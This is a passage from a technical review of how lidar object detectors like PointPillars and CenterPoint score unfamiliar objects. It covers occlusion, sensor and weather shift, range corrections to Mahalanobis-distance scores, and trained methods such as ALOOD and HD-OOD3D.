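PointPillars reads the hidden car's vector near the centre of the box. This point is about two metres in front of the rear face and 0.6 metres to the side of the visible strip, so any information about the car has to reach it through the convolutions from the car's two occupied pillars. The convolutions also bring in information from the van.

Cars hidden to this degree will probably get novelty scores that are too high. If they make up 1% of the training cars, the shift in their mean can raise their squared Mahalanobis distance by more than three standard deviations, according to the earlier formula for range bands. Hidden cars may also vary more than visible ones, since an obstacle can leave any part in view. The detector also has to guess the centre of the box from one corner, and if it guesses wrong, it reads the wrong cell.

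No experiment here reports novelty scores by occlusion level. Kösel and colleagues show one known vehicle, a mail delivery truck, that their trained classifier wrongly flagged as unknown, but they attribute the mistake to the truck's unusual appearance.

The effect of occlusion on novelty scores could be tested directly with only known objects. An engineer could make two copies of a fully visible car from a held-out scan, then delete the points that a simulated obstacle would hide from one copy and the same number of points at random from the other. Because both copies would have the same point count, the difference between their novelty scores would show the effect of occlusion.

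### A pedestrian pushing a cart

Two objects that share a few cells can cause difficulty even when neither is hidden. Kösel and colleagues show a nuScenes scene in which a pedestrian is holding a cart-like object, and CenterPoint detected a pedestrian and a bicycle. With cells of 0.8 metres, the centres of a person and a cart often lie in adjacent cells.

Suppose the vectors have 512 channels and pedestrians have an average squared distance of 512 from their own mean. A typical cart, standing alone, is 20 units from that mean, which adds 400. If each object's presence shifts the other's vector part of the way towards its own, the averages become:

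| Shift towards the other object | Person's squared distance | Cart's squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 512 | 912 |
| A quarter of the way | 537 | 737 |
| Halfway | 612 | 612 |

A threshold of about 566 accepts 95% of pedestrians. Slight mixing of the person's and cart's features therefore does little harm, but heavy mixing usually causes both to be flagged as unknown. If the cart has few points and the person dominates both feature vectors, the cart instead passes as a pedestrian. The 3×3 max-pooling used by Soum-Fontez and colleagues improved their overall results, but it makes heavy mixing more likely because the pooling windows of boxes in adjacent cells share six of their nine cells.

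The direct evidence is two selected pictures of results from the trained classifier of Kösel and colleagues. In one, the classifier correctly flagged a cart-like object. In the other, it flagged a stroller in a group of pedestrians, along with the extra boxes around it. Neither example tests a density score. Most unknown objects in nuScenes are carts and similar items, so it would be useful to know how often a score flags the people beside them.

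### An unknown object that shows a familiar part

If a parked car hides the lower metre of someone riding a mobility scooter ten metres away, KITTI's lidar would still record more than 100 points, but all of them would come from the rider's head and shoulders. A detector would reasonably label this a pedestrian. The internal features should resemble those of pedestrians in the training data, so the novelty score is likely to be too low. More beams would not help much, because the scooter would still be hidden.

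The closest evidence on occlusion and partial views comes from a test by Huang and colleagues, in which the Mahalanobis distance gave weak results on objects that PointPillars had mistaken for pedestrians. But they didn't record how much of each object was visible.

Its pasting procedure also moves each object to a new direction without whatever hid it, so a half-hidden sign can end up in the open with its lower part missing. An object pasted behind a wall remains visible. A test of occlusion would have to remove the points that the new scene hides.

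### When every object changes at once

A different sensor or heavy rain can alter the features of all objects, known and unknown. Li and colleagues call this "covariate shift" when the input changes but the classes stay the same, and use "semantic shift" for a change that introduces new classes. A density score responds to both, although only semantic shift means that an unknown object is present.

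Small shifts in the features can ruin a distance threshold. Suppose PointPillars' 384 channels are independent and Gaussian, and a new sensor moves the mean of each by 0.3 standard deviations. This adds $384 \times 0.3^2 \approx 35$ to the average squared distance. A threshold that flagged 5% of known objects on the old sensor would now flag about a third of them. With a shift of 0.5 standard deviations, it would flag about 93%.

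If the scores of unknown objects shift by about as much as those of known objects, AUROC may hardly change, because it depends only on how the scores are ranked. An engineer who checks only AUROC on the new sensor could then miss the large number of false alarms.

### Fewer beams

Wei and colleagues report that Waymo's lidar has 64 beams across 20°, with 2,258 points per beam, while nuScenes' has 32 beams across 40°, with 1,084 points per beam. If the beams were evenly spaced, a car would return about eight times as many points on Waymo as at the same range on nuScenes. Moving a car almost three times as far from the same sensor would reduce its points by the same factor.

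To isolate the effect of the beams, Wei and colleagues trained PointPillars on KITTI's 64-beam scans and tested it on thinned versions of KITTI's own validation scans. The figures are average precision for cars of moderate difficulty:

| Test scans | Detector used as it was | After the authors' retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 32 beams | 65.9% | 70.2% |
| 32 beams, half the points in each | 57.8% | 67.0% |
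| 16 beams | 47.5% | 59.9% |
| 16 beams, half the points in each | 38.8% | 55.2% |

The retraining uses thinned scans and pulls the features of each thinned region towards those that a network computes from a denser version. Training on 32-beam scans without this feature matching gave 67.0%, just 1.1 points more than using the 64-beam detector unchanged, so at 32 beams the mismatch between training and test scans reduced accuracy only slightly. Wei and colleagues report that the mismatch matters more when the gap in density is larger.

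Accuracy is a poor guide to how much a detector's features have changed. In *An Empirical Study of the Generalization Ability of Lidar 3D Object Detectors*, Eskandar, Zhang and colleagues (2024) took a PointPillars car detector trained on Waymo and tested it on KITTI, where its average precision was 10.5%. Changing only the size of the anchor boxes raised this to 65.1%. The feature maps were identical in both tests, because the anchors are not used to compute them.

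A change of sensor can also improve accuracy. Eskandar and colleagues found that detectors trained on 16-beam scans became more accurate when tested on 64-beam scans. Their features could still have shifted enough to produce a high novelty score.

The thinned scans would work very well for testing novelty scores, because each car appears in both versions at the same place and from the same angle, so any change in its score would come from the difference in beams. The published results include only detection accuracy.

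### A threshold moved between KITTI and nuScenes

Patel and Jung (2026), in *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis*, tested how a change of dataset affects a threshold, using a score based on disagreement between predicted boxes rather than on internal features. They trained four PointPillars networks on nuScenes and four on KITTI, and scored each detected car as one minus the average overlap of its four boxes. For correct detections, the median score was 0.23 on nuScenes and 0.12 on KITTI.

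A threshold chosen on one dataset could be too loose or too strict for the other. One threshold chosen on nuScenes accepted about 8% of the wrong detections on nuScenes but about 25% of those on KITTI. A stricter threshold chosen on KITTI rejected almost every correct detection on nuScenes. At this strict setting, thresholds also rejected most correct detections on the dataset they were chosen on, but a smaller share.

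The nuScenes threshold for the disagreement score was too lenient on KITTI, but this was not apparent from the AUROC. The score separated correct from wrong detections better on KITTI, with an AUROC of 90.5%, than on nuScenes, where it was 74.9%.

These results support the general concern about thresholds but do not prove it for feature-based scores. The sensor, the city and the trained networks all changed together. Patel and Jung also point out that neighbouring frames are not independent. When they counted whole drives instead, there were too few to confirm that the threshold had failed.

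### Merged scans and intensity

Merging successive nuScenes scans can leave trails behind moving objects. At 20 scans a second, ten scans span 0.45 seconds, so a car moving at 10 metres per second leaves a trail of 4.5 metres, which is longer than many cars. A parked car keeps a sharp outline. A density model has to assign high density to both, so that neither is flagged as unknown.

The number of merged scans also has to match between fitting and use. Just after the system starts, there can be too few earlier scans to merge. Similarly, an object that has just emerged from behind a van appears only in the latest scans, so it may look too sparse for its range and get a high score when a correct label matters most.

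Intensity can shift without a change in geometry. Huang and colleagues note that it can differ considerably between sensors. PointPillars feeds intensity directly into its first linear layer, so a change in calibration alters that layer's output. If a channel gives intensity a weight of 0.5, raising every reading from 0.4 to 0.8 adds 0.2 to that channel's output for every point. Wei and colleagues used only the x, y and z coordinates, so their cross-sensor results do not include this effect.

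### Rain and fog

Rain makes point clouds sparser and noisier and lowers their average intensity, according to the survey *Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*. Each of these changes can shift the features of ordinary objects. Spray behind a car can also add points that don't come from a solid surface. If the detector puts a box on the spray, a high novelty score is correct in one sense, but the self-driving car doesn't need to avoid the spray.

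Patel and Jung count 968 daytime rain frames among the 6,019 in the nuScenes validation set, about 16%, but Kösel and colleagues don't report novelty results by weather.

In Patel and Jung's test, rain had little effect on a second uncertainty score, which rises as the networks' confidence falls. Its median moved by at most 0.03 for both correct and wrong detections, and its AUROC went from 84.4% to 85.6%. However, the share of wrong detections rose from 33% to 42%, so an unchanged threshold let more of them through. The rain frames come from only 24 scenes, which also differ in location and traffic, and some may show only a wet road. Heavy rain or fog could have a much larger effect.

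Some feature-based methods may be more sensitive to such changes than others. In *ALOOD*, Kösel and colleagues mix 10% of a scene-wide vector into each object's vector. The scene-wide vector contains the maximum of each channel over the whole feature map, so one patch of spray could alter the vectors of all objects in the scan. They tested the method only on nuScenes and did not separate the results by weather.

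Two kinds of method from related work could help identify the cause of an alarm. *Energy-based Detection of Adverse Weather Effects in LiDAR Data* (2023) presents a method for detecting the points that spray, rain, snow and fog produce. An engineer could remove these points before running the detector. The survey also describes a learned anomaly score for rain that applies to the whole scan. If that score and the novelty scores of most objects rise together, the weather is a more likely cause than the presence of many unknown objects.

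## Corrections for range, point count and feature scale, and trained alternatives

An engineer can correct a novelty score for range without changing the detector by comparing each detection only with known objects at a similar range. None of the lidar studies examined here tested this correction. The published results are for trained classifiers and vary widely.

### A threshold or a Gaussian for each range band

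The smallest change is to keep the score and set a separate threshold for each range band. In the earlier one-channel example, near cars have a mean of 0, far cars have a mean of 4, and both have a standard deviation of 1. A tenth of the cars are far away. Each threshold below accepts 95% of the cars it applies to:

| Object | Pooled distance | One threshold (2.31) | Threshold per band (near 1.35, far 3.36) | Gaussian per band (threshold 1.96) |
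|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical far car, value 4 | 2.30 | Barely accepted | Accepted | Accepted (distance 0) |
| Near unknown object, value 3 | 1.66 | Missed | Flagged | Flagged (distance 3) |
| Far unknown object, value 0 | 0.26 | Missed | Missed | Flagged (distance 4) |

Separate thresholds spread false alarms evenly over the bands and detect the near unknown object. They can't detect the far one, because its pooled distance is lower than almost every far car's. A value of 0 stands out as unusual at that range only under a separate Gaussian for far cars.

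Setting a threshold for each range band takes little data. If the threshold is set for a 5% false-alarm rate using 100 held-out known objects in the band, the true rate has a standard deviation of about two percentage points. With 1,000 objects, the standard deviation is 0.7 points. To get one score for all ranges, an engineer can replace each object's feature distance with its percentile among held-out known objects in the same band.

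Fitting separate Gaussians requires far more data, and rare classes are the first to have too few examples. The nuScenes validation set has 2,381 bicycles, so four equal range bands would hold about 595 each. If their 512-channel vectors were independent and Gaussian, new bicycles would have an average squared distance of about 3,770 from their band's mean, compared with 512 for the bicycles used in the fit. Splitting each band again by point count would leave about 300 bicycles per group, too few for the covariance matrix to have an inverse.

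Almost all of this excess comes from estimating the covariances. Estimating only the mean from 595 bicycles adds less than 1 to an average squared distance of 512. A sensible compromise is therefore to estimate a separate mean for each class in each band, but one covariance per band, shared by all classes. If the 187,528 known objects in the validation set were split equally among four bands, the average squared distance of new objects would be about 1% too high.

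Sharing a covariance within each band also accounts for features spreading out more at long range. However, cars and pedestrians make up 61% of the known objects, so the shared covariance may describe distant bicycles poorly. Repeated views of the same bicycle also make all of these estimates too optimistic.

### Removing range and point count by regression

Regression avoids bands altogether. The engineer estimates how much range $R$ and point count $N$ move each channel, then removes that part:

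$$f = a_c + b\,\log R + d\,\log N + r$$

The vector $a_c$ belongs to class $c$, the slopes $b$ and $d$ are common to all classes, and $r$ is the remainder. A new detection has a different $r$ for each class, and its score is the smallest of their Mahalanobis distances. With ten classes and 512 channels, the regression has 6,144 coefficients, far fewer than the 131,328 distinct entries of the covariance matrix. The slopes for bicycles are estimated using data from cars and pedestrians too, which helps only if range affects all three classes in the same way.

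The relationship may also be nonlinear. In PointPillars, a pillar has no zero padding once it reaches 100 points, and at long range there are gaps between occupied pillars, so features could change abruptly. Adding squared terms or a few bands would help.

Removing the average shift also does not correct differences in spread. In the earlier example, far cars had twice the variance of near cars and so twice the average squared distance. Regression would leave this ratio unchanged, but dividing each squared distance by the average for known objects at that range would make the two averages equal.

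Correcting for point count needs more care than correcting for range, because an object's point count can be evidence that it is unknown. A low bin ten metres away may return half as many points as a standing person. If the detector labels the bin a pedestrian, a correction for point count compares it with half-hidden pedestrians, which may have similar features. A correction for range alone compares it mostly with fully visible pedestrians, so its low point count still helps to flag it as unknown. However, correcting for range alone does not remove the false alarms on half-hidden pedestrians.

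Correcting for range first therefore seems best, adding point count only if held-out known objects with few points still cause too many false alarms. Dividing the count by the number expected for a fully visible object at that range would separate occlusion from distance. In the earlier example, the car that returned 254 points at 10 metres would have a ratio of 0.2, and the car that returned 254 at 22 metres would have a ratio of about 1.

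The closest lidar precedent concerns detection accuracy on known classes. In *3D Object Detection From LiDAR Data Using Distance Dependent Feature Extraction*, Engels, Aranjuelo and colleagues (2020) trained one network on KITTI points within 25 metres of the sensor and another on points beyond that. Together, the two networks outperformed a single network at all of KITTI's difficulty levels, which supports the idea that near and far objects need different treatment. Huang and colleagues fitted their Gaussians by class, not by range.

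Range alone can raise the overall AUROC, so a test of these corrections should also compare AUROC within each range band. A good correction could lower the overall AUROC while raising it within every band.

### Subtracting a distance to all known objects

The relative Mahalanobis distance, which Müller and Hein attribute to Ren and colleagues (2021), compares two Gaussian models. One is the usual model with a mean for each class. The other is a single Gaussian fitted to all known objects together, which gives a squared distance $D_0^2$. The novelty score is

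$$S_{\text{rel}}(f) = \min_c D_c^2(f) - D_0^2(f)$$

This looks promising as a correction for range. If distance from the sensor makes cars, pedestrians and cyclists unusual in the same way, it should increase both terms, and the subtraction should remove the increase.

The subtraction removes much more than that, however. When the classes share a covariance, the covariance of the single Gaussian equals the shared one plus the covariance between the class means. The two models therefore differ only in directions along which the class means differ. After rescaling the space so that the shared covariance is the same in every direction, the offset of a vector has two parts:

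- a part $s$ inside the space spanned by the differences between class means
- a part $t$ at right angles to that space

Both squared distances contain the term $\lVert t\rVert^2$, so it cancels in the relative distance. The differences between three class means span at most two directions, so for a PointPillars detector with three classes, the relative distance is unaffected by at least 382 of the 384 feature directions. For CenterPoint with the ten nuScenes classes, it is unaffected by at least 503 of 512.

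An unknown object that differs from known ones only in the ignored directions gets no higher score than a typical car. Those directions can be useful for detection. In Kamoi and Kobayashi's test on photographs, the score worked slightly better without the nine directions of largest variance. Those nine contained nearly all the information that separates the classes, though they are not exactly the directions that the relative distance keeps.

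Published results for the relative distance come mostly from models with many more classes. Müller and Hein tested 44 image classifiers trained on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, so up to 999 directions survive the subtraction. Even there, the average gain was small:

| Average FPR-95 over 44 models | Original vectors | Vectors scaled to unit length |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | 42.5% | 34.9% |
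| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 41.8% | 38.9% |

The effect also varied widely between models. The relative distance improved FPR-95 from 41.6% to 36.9% for one SwinV2 model, but worsened it from 49.5% to 62.5% with ResNet50. The relative distance is a poor first choice for a detector with three classes. A direct correction for range removes less of the information that could reveal an unknown object.

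### Scaling features to unit length

Müller and Hein's own correction, Mahalanobis++, divides every vector by its length:

$$\hat f = \frac{f}{\lVert f\rVert_2}$$

The engineer estimates the means and covariance from these scaled vectors and scales each new vector before scoring it. This adds negligible computation and leaves the detector unchanged.

Scaling improved the Mahalanobis distance for 41 of the 44 models. Two of the three exceptions were vision transformers trained with a particular mix of augmentation and regularisation. Their vectors already had the regular lengths that the Gaussian model predicts, so scaling had little to correct.

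For the SwinV2 model, scaling reduced the measure of how much covariance differs between classes from 0.26 to 0.12. It also spread false alarms more evenly across classes. At a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images, the wrongly rejected images came from 634 of the 1,000 classes before scaling and 728 afterwards. A lidar study could compare range bands in the same way to check whether scaling reduces the share of false alarms that come from distant cars.

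The Mahalanobis distance can also fail on images with little variation, such as a single colour. These images often activate a network weakly and so produce short vectors, which the distance treats as familiar. With SwinV2, the plain distance accepted at least 10% of the images in 10 of 17 tests with simple artificial images, but with scaled vectors this happened in none of them. A box with three lidar points may produce similarly weak activations, although nobody has measured this.

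Scaling fully removes the effect of range only if distance changes every value in the vector by the same factor. For example, if a near car has the vector (3, 4) and distance halves both values, the far car's vector is (1.5, 2), and scaling turns both vectors into (0.6, 0.8). If distance halves only the second value, the far car's vector is (3, 2), which scales to (0.83, 0.55) and still differs from the near car's. Empty pillars can switch off some channels and leave others unchanged, so scaling will probably remove only part of the effect of range.

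### Novelty or point count in the length

Scaling throws the length away, which is a loss if unknown objects have unusual lengths. In *ALOOD*, Kösel and colleagues found length useful. Their method compares an object's vector $v$ with a text vector $t_c$ for each known class, and multiplies the highest cosine similarity by the length of $v$. For one class, the product is

$$\lVert v\rVert\,\frac{v\cdot t_c}{\lVert v\rVert\,\lVert t_c\rVert} = \frac{v\cdot t_c}{\lVert t_c\rVert}$$

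The length cancels, leaving the projection of $v$ onto the text vector. A low value indicates an unknown object. Including the length helped with all three types of score tested.

Kösel and colleagues suggest that unknown objects activate the network differently because training included only known ones. Lower point counts could also explain the difference, because most unknown objects in nuScenes are carts, bins and similar items, which are smaller than cars and return fewer points at the same range. *ALOOD* does not compare vector lengths at equal range or point count, so its results cannot separate these explanations. The vectors also include information about the box.

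The finding and Müller and Hein's advice are more compatible than they first appear. In *ALOOD*, a short vector suggests that an object is unknown, but in the SwinV2 model it lowered the Mahalanobis distance, which makes an object look more familiar. An engineer could therefore scale the vectors to the same length before computing the distance, and use each vector's original length as a second score by comparing it with those of known objects at the same range.

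Argoverse 2 has enough unknown objects to test whether the length of an object's feature vector indicates novelty. One test would be to match each unknown object with known objects of similar range and point count and compare their vector lengths. If the difference in length disappeared, point count would be its likely cause. Another would be to delete points at random from nearby cars and measure how their vector lengths change.

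### Training the detector to separate its classes

Retraining can change the features themselves. During training, a contrastive loss pulls vectors of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. In a 2022 master's thesis with the same title as the PointPillars study, Van Duong Nguyen, one of that study's two lead authors, proposed adding such a loss to a lidar detector.

The loss was meant to improve both the detection of known objects and the novelty scores. The thesis abstract reports an improvement over the baseline on KITTI, but it gives no figures and does not state how much the loss contributed. The abstract alone is therefore weak evidence that the loss helps to find unknown objects, and the conference paper does not list the loss among its contributions.

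Perez, Agudo and colleagues, in *Class Prototypical Loss for Enhanced Feature Separation in 3D Object Detection*, report more detail. They built the Mahalanobis distance into the training of a two-stage CenterPoint in three steps:

1. Train the first stage as usual.
2. For each class, compute a prototype, which consists of the mean $\mu_c$ and covariance $S_c$ of the class's feature vectors. Use only annotated objects with at least 60 lidar points.
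3. Train the second stage with an extra loss, the average distance of all $N$ annotated objects from the prototypes of their own classes:

$$L_{\text{CP}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{x}\sqrt{(f_x-\mu_c)^\top S_c^{-1}(f_x-\mu_c)}$$

Because of the 60-point minimum, the prototypes describe mainly nearby objects when the detector uses a single scan. In one nuScenes scan, the rear of a car returns fewer than 60 points beyond about 16 metres, and a standing pedestrian beyond about 10 metres. The loss has no minimum point count, so training pulls the features of distant cars towards those of near ones.

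This could reduce false alarms on distant cars, but it could also make the detector give distant unknown objects the features of near cars and pedestrians, because the loss has no term that separates the features of unknown objects from those of known classes.

Detection accuracy improved most when the input was sparse. On nuScenes, the loss raised mean average precision from 42.71 to 46.56 with one scan. With ten merged scans, the best version raised it from 67.04 to 68.80. This version updates the prototypes after every epoch and adds a loss that pushes objects away from the prototypes of other classes. The larger gain with one scan is consistent with a benefit for sparse objects, but there is no breakdown by point count. The detector runs at the same speed as before.

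Perez and colleagues measured class separation as the average distance between vectors of two classes, divided by the average distance within those classes. With ten scans, this ratio rose from 1.31 to 1.99 in the most accurate version, but only from 1.10 to 1.25 among similar classes, such as bicycles and motorcycles. Another version reached an overall ratio of 2.90 but was slightly less accurate, so greater separation doesn't always mean better detection.

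They did not test novelty detection. Their detector produced fewer false detections and gave the remaining ones lower confidence, which is useful because many of the unknown objects discussed here are background objects that the detector has mislabelled. But the features of a rubbish bin could still fall inside a tight cluster of pedestrian features, which would give the bin a low novelty score.

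In a more encouraging side experiment, they trained CenterPoint with a single class, "object", in place of the ten nuScenes classes. A t-SNE plot of its features still showed cars, pedestrians and other classes in separate groups, although similar classes mixed more. The network had evidently learned to separate classes without being trained to, and it might do the same for unknown objects. The experiment is only suggestive because all of these objects were in the training data, and a t-SNE plot can distort distances.

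Setting the threshold on held-out drives matters even more with this loss, because training directly reduces the distances of the training objects.

### A classifier taught on rescaled objects

A trained classifier can learn which features indicate novelty, but it needs examples of unknown objects. Kösel and colleagues made theirs from known objects:

1. Leave out objects with fewer than five points and select half of the rest at random.
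2. Choose a scaling factor separately for length, width and height. It lies between 0.1 and 0.5 with a probability of 80%, and between 1.5 and 3 otherwise.
3. Label the rescaled objects as unknown.
4. Run the fixed detector and train a three-layer network to tell the rescaled objects from the ordinary ones.

About half of the rescaled objects shrink in all three dimensions. Almost all of the others shrink in some dimensions and grow in others, which gives them unusual shapes. Scaling all dimensions by the same factor raised the FPR-95 from 37.0% to 39.0%.

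The network receives the 512-channel neck vector, the seven numbers that define the box, the logits and the predicted class. Adding the box to the neck vector reduced the FPR-95 from 39.5% to 39.0%, and adding the logits and class instead of the box reduced it to 38.0%. The classifier adds about 2 milliseconds per scan.

Since the box contains the object's position, the classifier could in principle learn what is normal at each range. It does not receive the point count, and its training examples may mislead it about how many points an object should have. Shrinking the rear of a car at 10 metres to 30% of its width and height leaves all 1,270 points in place, but a real object of that size at that range would return about 114. The classifier could therefore learn to treat unusually dense points as a sign of novelty, although real bins and carts do not have unusually dense points.

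Results for the two versions of CenterPoint, both from *ALOOD*, show how fragile this approach can be:

| Score | Voxel: FPR-95 | Voxel: AUROC | Voxel: AUPR-E | Pillar: FPR-95 | Pillar: AUROC | Pillar: AUPR-E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax maximum | 44.60% | 88.87% | 13.74% | 45.99% | 90.44% | 19.26% |
| Classifier taught on rescaled objects | 36.96% | 88.96% | 24.68% | 66.74% | 84.17% | 10.17% |
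| *ALOOD* | 37.26% | 90.15% | 21.52% | 38.78% | 91.18% | 24.66% |

Even on the voxel version, the classifier had practically the same AUROC as the softmax maximum. It did better on AUPR-E and FPR-95, which matter more for alarms. On the pillar version, it did worse on every measure.

*ALOOD* describes its method as generalising better but does not investigate why the older classifier failed. The artificial density of the training examples may partly explain the failure, because crowding many points into a few pillars can change their features. Thinning each shrunken object to a realistic number of points before training would test this explanation.

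### Labels from the detector's own false detections

Soum-Fontez and colleagues looked for better training examples. Their method, HD-OOD3D, also trains a small network on features, boxes and logits. It labels unknown objects automatically by taking, from each scan, the five most confident boxes that do not overlap an annotated known object. Five boxes worked better than 2, 10 or 20, and was close to the average number of unknown objects per scan.

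They compared several sources of examples on Argoverse 2, using the same network each time. The last row is ODIN, which needs no extra training:

| Examples of unknown objects used in training | AUROC | FPR-95 | AUPR-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known feature vectors with random noise added | 66.5% | 84.5% | 3.7% |
| Inserted computer models | 70.6% | 78.7% | 5.0% |
| Blends of two known objects | 72.1% | 72.4% | 7.4% |
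| Rescaled known objects | 77.2% | 75.3% | 6.3% |
| Five most confident unmatched boxes | 81.9% | 68.2% | 8.8% |
| Real unknown objects with their true labels | 86.8% | 51.1% | 20.0% |
| None (ODIN) | 85.9% | 61.6% | 9.8% |

Automatic labels beat rescaling on all three measures, but ODIN beat every classifier trained without true labels. Soum-Fontez and colleagues conclude that trained classifiers are better than scores computed from the output, but their table supports this only when someone has labelled the unknown objects for training. These labels also make the test easier, because the classifier learns from the same 11 categories it is tested on.

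As *ALOOD* points out, automatic labelling also requires training drives that contain unknown objects and a detector that puts boxes on them. The annotations have to be complete too. If annotators missed a distant pedestrian that the detector found, the classifier could learn that distant pedestrians are unknown, which would increase the false alarms that the range corrections are meant to reduce.

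The five boxes will often be on the same few kinds of roadside object. *Neural Distribution Prior for LiDAR Out-of-Distribution Detection*, which scores individual points, found this to be a serious problem with unlabelled objects such as bins, parking meters and lamps. On the STU validation set, a network trained with only points from these objects as unknown examples reached an average precision of 2.1%, compared with 67.1% when trained instead on artificial bumps made by raising patches of road with smooth random noise.

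The full method also uses the unlabelled points, with a softer target that treats them as uncertain examples. It multiplies each novelty score by a learned weight to correct for the imbalance between common and rare classes. Its average precision was 74.2% on the validation set and 61.3% on the test set, where the best earlier method reached 5.2%. Without the learned weight, average precision on the validation set fell to 58.7%.

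These results suggest trying a mixture of artificial bumps and automatic labels for boxes, with less weight on the automatic labels. The results are for points, so they don't show that artificial bumps would work better than automatic labels for boxes. The learned weight corrects for class but not for range, although a version for boxes could take range as an extra input.

### Comparing objects with text

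*ALOOD* needs no examples of unknown objects. It uses the text encoder of CLIP, a model trained to match images with their descriptions, and works as follows:

1. Two extra convolutional layers adapt the neck map of the fixed detector, and the method reads a vector at the centre of the box.
2. It mixes in the scene-wide vector and appends a 64-number encoding of the box.
3. A linear layer turns the result into a vector of the same length as CLIP's text vectors.
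4. Training pulls this vector towards the text vector of a sentence about the object, such as "This object is a pedestrian." Some sentences also give the object's position, size and heading.
5. In use, the method compares the vector with one stored sentence per known class. The text encoder no longer has to run.

On the voxel version of CenterPoint, *ALOOD* performed about as well as the rescaling classifier, with a slightly worse FPR-95 and a better AUROC. On the pillar version, its FPR-95 was 28 points lower than the classifier's. It also beat the softmax maximum on all three measures with both versions, which makes it the most consistent of the trained methods on nuScenes. No one has published its results on Argoverse 2, where rescaling did poorly.

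Kösel and colleagues removed parts of the method to see what each contributed on the voxel version:

| Inputs to the linear layer | FPR-95 | AUROC | AUPR-E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neck vector | 46.2% | 88.0% | 12.9% |
| Adapted neck vector | 47.7% | 87.8% | 11.6% |
| Adapted neck vector and scene | 46.4% | 88.7% | 13.1% |
| Adapted neck vector and box | 37.3% | 90.1% | 20.2% |
| Adapted neck vector, scene and box | 37.3% | 90.2% | 21.5% |

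Without the box, the method was slightly worse than the softmax maximum on all three measures, so nearly all of the method's lead comes from box geometry.

The gain probably comes from the object's size rather than from a correction for range. The box passes only through linear layers, and the final score is a projection, so the score for any one class changes linearly with the position coordinates x and y. A linear function cannot apply the same correction to objects 40 metres ahead and 40 metres behind while applying a different one to nearby objects, but it can lower the score of an object classified as a pedestrian if its box is too wide. Removing position and size from the box one at a time would show which of them produces the gain.

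The contribution of the language is less clear. Rewording the sentences changed the FPR-95 by at most one point, and leaving out position, size and heading raised it by 1.3 points. The experiments don't include a network that takes the same inputs but learns its own vector for each class instead of using text. If such a network did equally well, the text encoder would be unnecessary.

Density scores have so far used only the feature vector, but the importance of the box suggests adding its size. An engineer could fit a Gaussian to the logarithms of length, width and height for each class and add the box's squared distance from that Gaussian to the novelty score. Each class needs only three means and six covariance entries, so even rare classes have enough data.
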